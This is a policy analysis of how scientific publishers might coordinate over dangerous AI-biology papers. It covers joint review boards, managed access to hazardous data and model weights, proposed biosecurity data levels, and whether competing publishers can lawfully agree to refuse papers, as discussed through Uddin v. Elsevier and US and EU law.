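The American Society for Microbiology already has a board for its own journals, the Responsible Publications Committee. Michael Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the society set it up after the bird flu dispute. Its members, a diverse group of experts, discuss papers that raise dual-use concerns. By 2025 the committee had asked authors for changes but had not rejected any paper over biosafety or biosecurity.

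A joint board would serve several publishers. An editor worried about a manuscript would tell the authors and send it to the board through a secure system. The board would choose perhaps five reviewers, including virologists, a machine-learning researcher and a security specialist. Each would write an opinion before seeing the others', and within about four weeks they would recommend open publication, changes, managed access or refusal. The editor would still make the decision. The board would keep its file, so if another member journal asked about the same manuscript, it would get the same advice unless the authors had new evidence.

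Some people who handle this work want more help. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that bioRxiv and medRxiv have an escalating review process for worrying submissions but need more resources. He wanted "a process for knowing what is something we should worry about". Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which builds and funds biological AI models, said the organization had struggled to find guidance on what to release.

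A board would be most useful to small journals, which have the least expertise of their own. Conferences and preprint servers could consult it too, although four weeks is a long time for a server that normally posts papers within days. The board would miss papers submitted to venues that did not belong to it, and those whose editors failed to notice a problem.

The board's cost looks manageable for large publishers. Suppose the member journals receive 500,000 biology papers a year and find a concern in one of every 2,600, as *Nature* and its sister journals did between 2004 and 2008. The board would get about 190 papers a year. If five experts spent a day on each, they would need about 960 days in total, which is the work of four to five full-time staff. But qualified reviewers are scarce, and AI-biology papers may raise concerns more often than papers did 20 years ago.

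The main objection is that a joint board's mistakes would affect all its members. The most cautious expert might also dominate, as James Diggans found when he and his colleagues sought reviews of the DNA-screening study. Voting would limit that expert's influence. Requiring two of the five experts to object before the board advised against open publication would prevent most false alarms, but the board would miss more of the subtly dangerous papers. A fresh panel could hear appeals.

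Publishers would also have to agree on who runs the board. Some participants in the National Academies workshop suggested a working group within the US executive branch. Government experts might know more about actual threats, but publishers and authors in other countries might not trust them. Fouchier and Osterhaus, for example, objected to researchers everywhere following one country's advice. Others at the workshop wanted international collaboration on controlled access so that the rules would not centre on the United States.

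### Managed access through a third party

*Science* used managed access in October 2025 for Microsoft's study of DNA-order screening. The project began in late 2023, when researchers preparing a case study for a workshop found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past some screening software. They kept the finding confidential while they worked on a fix, as security researchers do with a new software flaw, and spent ten months on tests and fixes with DNA-synthesis companies and other partners. Microsoft reports that they made the work public only after the fixes were in wide use.

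Microsoft and its partners still had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted everything public so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to withhold details that might help someone misuse it.

The solution was to publish the paper openly and give the hazardous data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Researchers who want access state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a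 promise not to disclose it.

Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material openly once the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay permanently for storing the material and running the programme. The editors of *Science* accepted these terms.

In 2012 nobody would take on this job for the bird flu papers. IBBIS now does it for one study, but that study's authors wanted restrictions and a company could pay for them. The invented group does not want restrictions and probably cannot fund an endowment. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the workshop that academic groups and small start-ups lack the money for such systems, so government funders would have to help. She also said journals' policies would have to fit with managed access. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) has since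 set out a general approach for tools such as the group's model.

Any journal could offer managed access, and authors could also use it for preprints and conference papers. Simple tools already exist for data and code. Smith and Sandbrink point to Harvard Dataverse, an archive where authors can restrict access to files while leaving the descriptions searchable. Dryad's staff check submissions for sensitive data and refer some authors to archives with tighter controls. But managed access can't stop authors from refusing it and posting their files elsewhere.

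An AI model is harder to restrict than a data set. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the workshop that people either have access to a biological design system or they do not, and that once anyone has access "it's out of your control". This is a strong objection to handing out a model's weights. The third party could instead keep the weights and let approved researchers send queries to the model. It could then also block some harmful uses, but it would need powerful computers as well as a committee.

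Restrictions also slow legitimate research. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that researchers find some of its decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. Judging applicants by their institutions' records could exclude good scientists at less-known universities. Deadlines, published criteria and an appeal process would reduce these problems but would have drawbacks of their own.

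Smith and Sandbrink also warn that authors with fabricated or badly documented data might invent a security concern to avoid scrutiny. A journal should therefore give its peer reviewers access to the restricted material before accepting the paper. This adds to the reviewers' work, but without it nobody outside the research group would have checked the results.

### Restricting data before anyone trains a model

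Managed access at publication comes too late if the authors have already posted their files. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict some data much earlier, before most AI developers could obtain them. More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls against harmful uses of AI at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from them:

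| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Verified identity and closer monitoring |
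| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, and work in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity | Advance screening and the strictest security |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their code on data held in a trusted research environment, and only checked results could leave. England's OpenSAFELY system already handles health records this way. For models trained on the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues also propose barring researchers from exporting the raw weights.

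The invented group's antibody results would probably fall under BDL-3 or BDL-4. If the group had trained its model on such data in a secure environment, it would have no copy of the weights to post. This restriction does more than any journal policy could, because it applies wherever the group publishes.

But the proposal covers only newly created data. The viral genomes the group used are probably already public, and anyone could train a similar model on them. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what viruses do are especially important for dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models generally don't need such measurements.

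Under one proposal, the US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules that bind companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Journals could ask for the committee's decision at submission, and it would serve as a review certificate. Secure environments with enough computing power for AI would be expensive, so Congress would fund a platform that small laboratories could use. The rules would lift restrictions on data about pathogens causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

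*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026) calls on governments, funders and other organisations to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and to reassess the limits regularly. Other leading countries would have to adopt similar rules, because otherwise a group could do the work in a country without them.

### What the invented group would do

The points from the earlier bargaining example can show how each form affects the group's choice. Accepting the first editor's offer is worth 80 points, because managed access takes 20 off the value of publishing there. A rival leading journal is worth 90 after the delay if it sets no conditions, and 70 if it asks for the same restrictions. If *q* is the chance that the rival asks for them, and the group is sure the rival wants the paper, leaving is worth

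90 − 20*q*.

The group therefore does better to accept the first offer whenever *q* is above one half. The values of *q* below are invented, and reflect how likely each form of coordination is to carry the first editor's condition to the second journal.

| Form of coordination | Chance that the rival sets the same condition | Value of accepting the first offer | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
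| None | 20% | 80 | 86 |
| Common policy with a declaration | 40% | 80 | 82 |
| Shared notice | 60% | 80 | 78 |
| Joint expert board | 80% | 80 | 74 |
| Certificate requiring restricted access | 100% | 80 | 70 |
| Easier managed access, no other coordination | 20% | 92 | 88 |

In the last row, managed access takes away only 8 points instead of 20, on the assumption that a third party hosts the model for free, answers applicants quickly and gives the restricted files a citable record. The group would then accept the first offer even if it knew the rival would set no conditions, because 92 is more than 90. This holds whenever managed access takes away less than 10 points. The other four forms work only by making the alternatives worse, so they are weaker against authors with a good alternative outside the scheme.

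After an outright refusal, staying with the first journal is worth nothing to the group. Suppose posting the paper, weights and antibody results online is worth 25 points. If every journal refused the paper, the group would gain by posting everything. If every journal instead offered to publish it under managed access, the group would accept, and the weights and antibody results would stay restricted. Joint refusal could therefore lead to a more dangerous release than a joint offer, unless the group dropped the work because of the refusals.

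## May competing publishers lawfully agree to refuse papers?

Competing publishers can probably adopt a common standard for dangerous papers without breaking competition law. Agreeing that they will all refuse a particular paper would be much riskier in both the United States and the European Union. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of agreement. The closest case is a US class action over publishers' shared ethical principles, which a judge dismissed in January 2026 without deciding whether the principles were reasonable.

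### Why a joint refusal can break the law

A journal may refuse a paper for almost any reason, just as a shop may stop stocking a brand. But if all the shops in a town agree to drop the brand, its maker can't sell it there, and no shop has to worry that a rival will profit by keeping it. Competition lawyers call this kind of agreement a group boycott.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They first ask whether the competitors made an agreement or acted alike independently. If they did make an agreement, courts then ask whether it was unreasonable.

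Courts would probably judge an agreement to refuse dangerous papers under the rule of reason, because they have been slow to condemn professional bodies' rules automatically. They condemn price-fixing and a few other practices almost automatically, including some boycotts by powerful firms, but judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. Under that rule, the plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

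The publishers' best argument would be that refusing a handful of papers among millions hardly affects competition. Their actual motive, safety, might count for less. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and that only Congress can decide otherwise. Publishers could reply that they would still compete for every other paper, but a judge might not let them argue that competing for the dangerous ones could cause a pandemic.

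Press freedom would not exempt publishers from antitrust law either. In 1945 the Associated Press, a cooperative of newspapers, cited press freedom to defend rules that kept its news from members' competitors. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects the freedom to publish but not the "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing".

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between businesses, and decisions by their trade associations, whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement can be exempt if it brings economic or technical benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted some professional rules that serve other public interests. In 2002 it upheld a Dutch ban on partnerships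 between lawyers and accountants, which the Dutch bar considered necessary for the proper practice of law. But in 2023, in a case about a breakaway football league, the court held that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and collective boycotts are often treated as having that object.

Whether the agreement is lawful therefore depends largely on its terms. If the publishers issue a standard and each journal applies it independently, the invented group can still persuade a second editor that its paper is safe. Harris mentions one such standard, under which editors would not publish research that had bypassed a required risk assessment. Authors would know the condition in advance and could meet it. If publishers instead agreed to refuse any paper that one of them had refused, the second editor would have to refuse the group's paper.

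A large publisher could refuse a paper at every journal it owns without needing an agreement between competitors, because US law generally treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as one business. Journals that belong to scientific societies and only use the publisher's services might count as separate businesses.

### Uddin v. Elsevier

In September 2024, Lucina Uddin, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, sued six large publishers (Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer, Wiley, Sage, Taylor & Francis and Springer Nature) and their trade association, STM, which runs the Integrity Hub. Three other academics later joined the case. The original complaint put the six publishers' combined revenue from peer-reviewed journals at $10 billion in 2023, according to Higher Ed Dive, whose publisher is controlled by the owner of Taylor & Francis.

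The academics based their case on ethical principles that STM issued in about 2013. They argued that these amounted to agreements not to pay peer reviewers, to let authors submit to only one journal at a time, and to stop authors from sharing their findings during review. The *Amended Complaint* (2024), filed by the academics' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, accuses the publishers of having "agreed not to compete with each other for manuscripts". The academics argued that without the single-submission rule, authors could compare offers and journals would have to decide faster.

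That rule also matters for security refusals. The first editor can ask the invented group for managed access partly because the group does not know whether a rival would take the paper. If the group could submit to *Nature* and *Science* at once, it might have an unconditional offer before it had to answer. So if the academics win, venue shopping could become easier, even though their case does not concern dangerous research.

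The publishers replied that the principles were guidance that required nothing of them, and that in any case the academics had not shown an unreasonable restraint of trade. Judge Gonzalez dismissed the case on 30 January 2026 in his *Memorandum & Order* (2026). He found that the single-submission principle was "designed to guide, not govern". Because he found no agreement, he did not have to consider whether any restraint was reasonable. He also refused to let the academics amend their complaint again. STM's *Statement on dismissal of Uddin v. Elsevier BV (E.D.N.Y.)* (2026) welcomed the decision as consistent with its position throughout.

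Part of his reasoning is open to doubt. He relied on the phrases "in general" and "sometimes justifiable", but in the principle those phrases refer to publishing the same work twice. The sentence on simultaneous submission has no exceptions and calls the practice "unethical behaviour" and "unacceptable". His point that the principle does not order publishers to do anything is stronger. The academics had told him they were not asking the court to infer collusion from the publishers' similar conduct, so he considered only the text of the principles, not how publishers applied them.

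The academics appealed, complaining that the judge had ignored how publishers put the written rules into practice, according to *Academics Ask 2nd Circ. To Revive Publisher Conspiracy Suit* (Koenig, 2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that favours strong competition law, filed a brief supporting them. Some of its board members or their law firms represent the academics, but the institute says they played no part in its decision to file.

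The brief cites the academics' allegations that STM requires members to follow the principles and that publishers enforce them with software that detects duplicate submissions. It compares the case with one about FIFA, football's world governing body, which had called a restriction on where leagues could play matches a "sporting principle". In 2023 the same appeals court held that the restriction was direct evidence of an agreement, because FIFA's members had promised to obey its policies. The court does not appear to have ruled on the academics' appeal yet.

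### What the case means for security agreements

The publishers won because their principles did not bind them, but a security agreement that binds nobody does little to stop venue shopping. If publishers promised to honour each other's refusals, they would be admitting to an agreement and would have to defend it as reasonable, which was never tested in *Uddin*. The ratings of legal risk below are rough judgements, since no court has considered any of these arrangements:

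| What publishers agree on | Who decides about each paper | Likely legal risk | Could a member journal still publish a refused paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published set of questions and safeguards | Each journal | Low | Yes |
| Non-binding advice from a joint board | Each journal | Low to moderate | Yes |
| Notices of earlier refusals | Each journal | Moderate | Yes |
| Refusing any paper that a member has refused | The first journal to refuse | High | No |

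Notices carry some legal risk even when every editor remains free to publish. Gonzalez lists circumstances that can help show a secret agreement when competitors act alike, including frequent communication between them and conduct against their own economic interest. If several journals rejected a landmark paper soon after receiving a notice, an author's lawyers could cite both as evidence. A record of each editor's separate reasons would help the publishers defend themselves.

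Calling the rules "guidance" might not work as well in Europe, because EU courts have sometimes treated a trade association's recommendation as a decision under Article 101 even though it did not formally bind members.

The cost of a lawsuit could discourage publishers even if they expected to win. In 2024 the social media company X sued a group of advertisers, claiming they had used shared standards on harmful content to organise a boycott. Within days their trade association closed the programme that had set the standards, saying the dispute had drained its resources. X lost in a Texas court and has appealed, according to Law360's *X Corp. Asks 5th Circ To Revive Advertiser Boycott Suit*.

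Publishers also face political scrutiny. A letter of 1 December 2026, released by the Office of Senator Grassley (2026), stated that "academic publishing and professional standard setting are not above the law" and asked the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to study whether commercial practices in academic publishing undermine competition and research integrity.

Publishers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter would not stop authors from suing. Congress could go further and exempt a narrow agreement from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats.

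### Could governments require journals to refuse?

A law requiring every journal to refuse certain papers would avoid the competition problem, but US policy and the Constitution leave little room for one. The choice between open publication and classification in the bird flu dispute came from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. It covers government-funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

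A president could replace the directive, but the government could still classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) quotes the NSABB's 2016 advice that the government has "no authority to mandate redaction, restriction, or classification" of other publications.

Officials have more control over research they pay for. They could make prepublication review a condition of a grant, although Harris notes that the work would then probably lose its exemption from export controls. US policy has sometimes favored openness instead. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that from 2013, one of the seven conditions for US health department funding of bird flu experiments was that researchers were expected to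 share the information broadly. Epstein adds that US rules on such research, through the 2024 policy, applied only to government-funded work, and that covering private work would take new regulations or legislation.

US courts presume that an order to stop someone from publishing, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional under the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979, however, a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge relied on a law that restricts information about nuclear weapons, no matter who produces it. There is no equivalent law for pathogens. The order did not stop other publishers, and the government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

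Officials cannot avoid these limits by threatening publishers in private. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Officials may still advise a journal, as they did over bird flu, if the journal is free to ignore the advice.

### The Dutch export licence

Export controls have come closest to giving a government a veto over a biology paper. They cover technical information as well as goods, so sending a manuscript abroad can count as an export. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his bird flu paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence that April.

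Ron Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over whether he had needed an export licence to publish his bird flu paper. EU export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in 2013 a Dutch court held that neither exemption covered the paper. An appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, so whether the exemptions apply remains unsettled. Yoshihiro Kawaoka published his own bird flu paper without an export licence because US rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish.

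Harris sees some value in licensing. Officials may still grant a licence where one is required, and the process gives them a legal way to decide who may see sensitive details. That could help with managed access, where someone has to make such decisions anyway. But each application takes time, and a foreign researcher might need both a licence and approval from the organisation that holds the files.

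It is less clear how these controls apply to a model. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, but in May it announced that it was scrapping the rule. The rule exempted published weights and applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Evo 2 would have been exempt on both counts, because its weights are published and its training took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

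### Recent rules and national borders

The main recent rules regulate funding, AI development or exports, not which papers journals must refuse. In the United States, a May 2025 executive order on dangerous biological research called for grant terms under which violators could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy that followed in July 2026 largely exempts computational work, as described earlier. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but it excludes models built solely for scientific research. China's rules on dual-use exports, in force since December 2024, cover technical data on listed items, so they could affect a Chinese author who sends such data abroad, whatever the journal's policy.

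A national rule also has limited reach. In *Uddin*, Gonzalez dismissed the claims against three foreign companies in the Informa and Wolters Kluwer groups partly because they had too little contact with the United States. A government trying to stop a paper might face a similar obstacle if the journal was abroad. It could punish an author at home, but a co-author in another country could post the same files.

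### Who should have the final say?

The philosophers Evans and colleagues argue that governments should be able to censor dual-use research in exceptional cases. Editors may lack the security expertise or classified information needed to judge the danger, and authors and publishers gain from publication. Harris extends the concern about conflicts of interest to the agencies that fund the research, which may not want to restrict it. A government is also accountable to voters and courts. An author can challenge an official ban under the First Amendment, but not a private publisher's refusal.

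Editors and academics have good reasons to resist such a power. Officials can use security as a pretext, and in 2020 some Chinese universities told researchers that papers on the origin of the coronavirus needed official approval. Even honest regulators have an incentive to be too strict, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, because people will blame them for a disaster but rarely credit them for a cure that openness made possible. Scientists may then avoid useful projects for fear that the results might be suppressed. If editors decide independently, one journal can publish a paper that another wrongly refused.

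Evans and colleagues would give the power to a body independent of elected politicians and research funders. They note that the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the disputed research, also ran the NSABB and dismissed its original members in 2014. They would allow censorship only if it served a compelling interest, was narrowly targeted and used the least restrictive means. These tests would also suit a publishers' board, which has no constitutional duty to respect free speech. A board would also need to explain its decisions. The senators complain in their letter that disputes over editorial decisions have raised doubts about whether journals consider competing explanations fairly, and a joint refusal with secret reasons would invite the same complaint.

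Restrictions are easier to justify if they are temporary. Evans and colleagues give the example of the botulinum toxin sequence, which researchers released in June 2015 once it was clear that an existing antitoxin worked. It might never become safe to release the invented group's weights, because someone could use them to design viruses that no existing vaccine or drug can stop.
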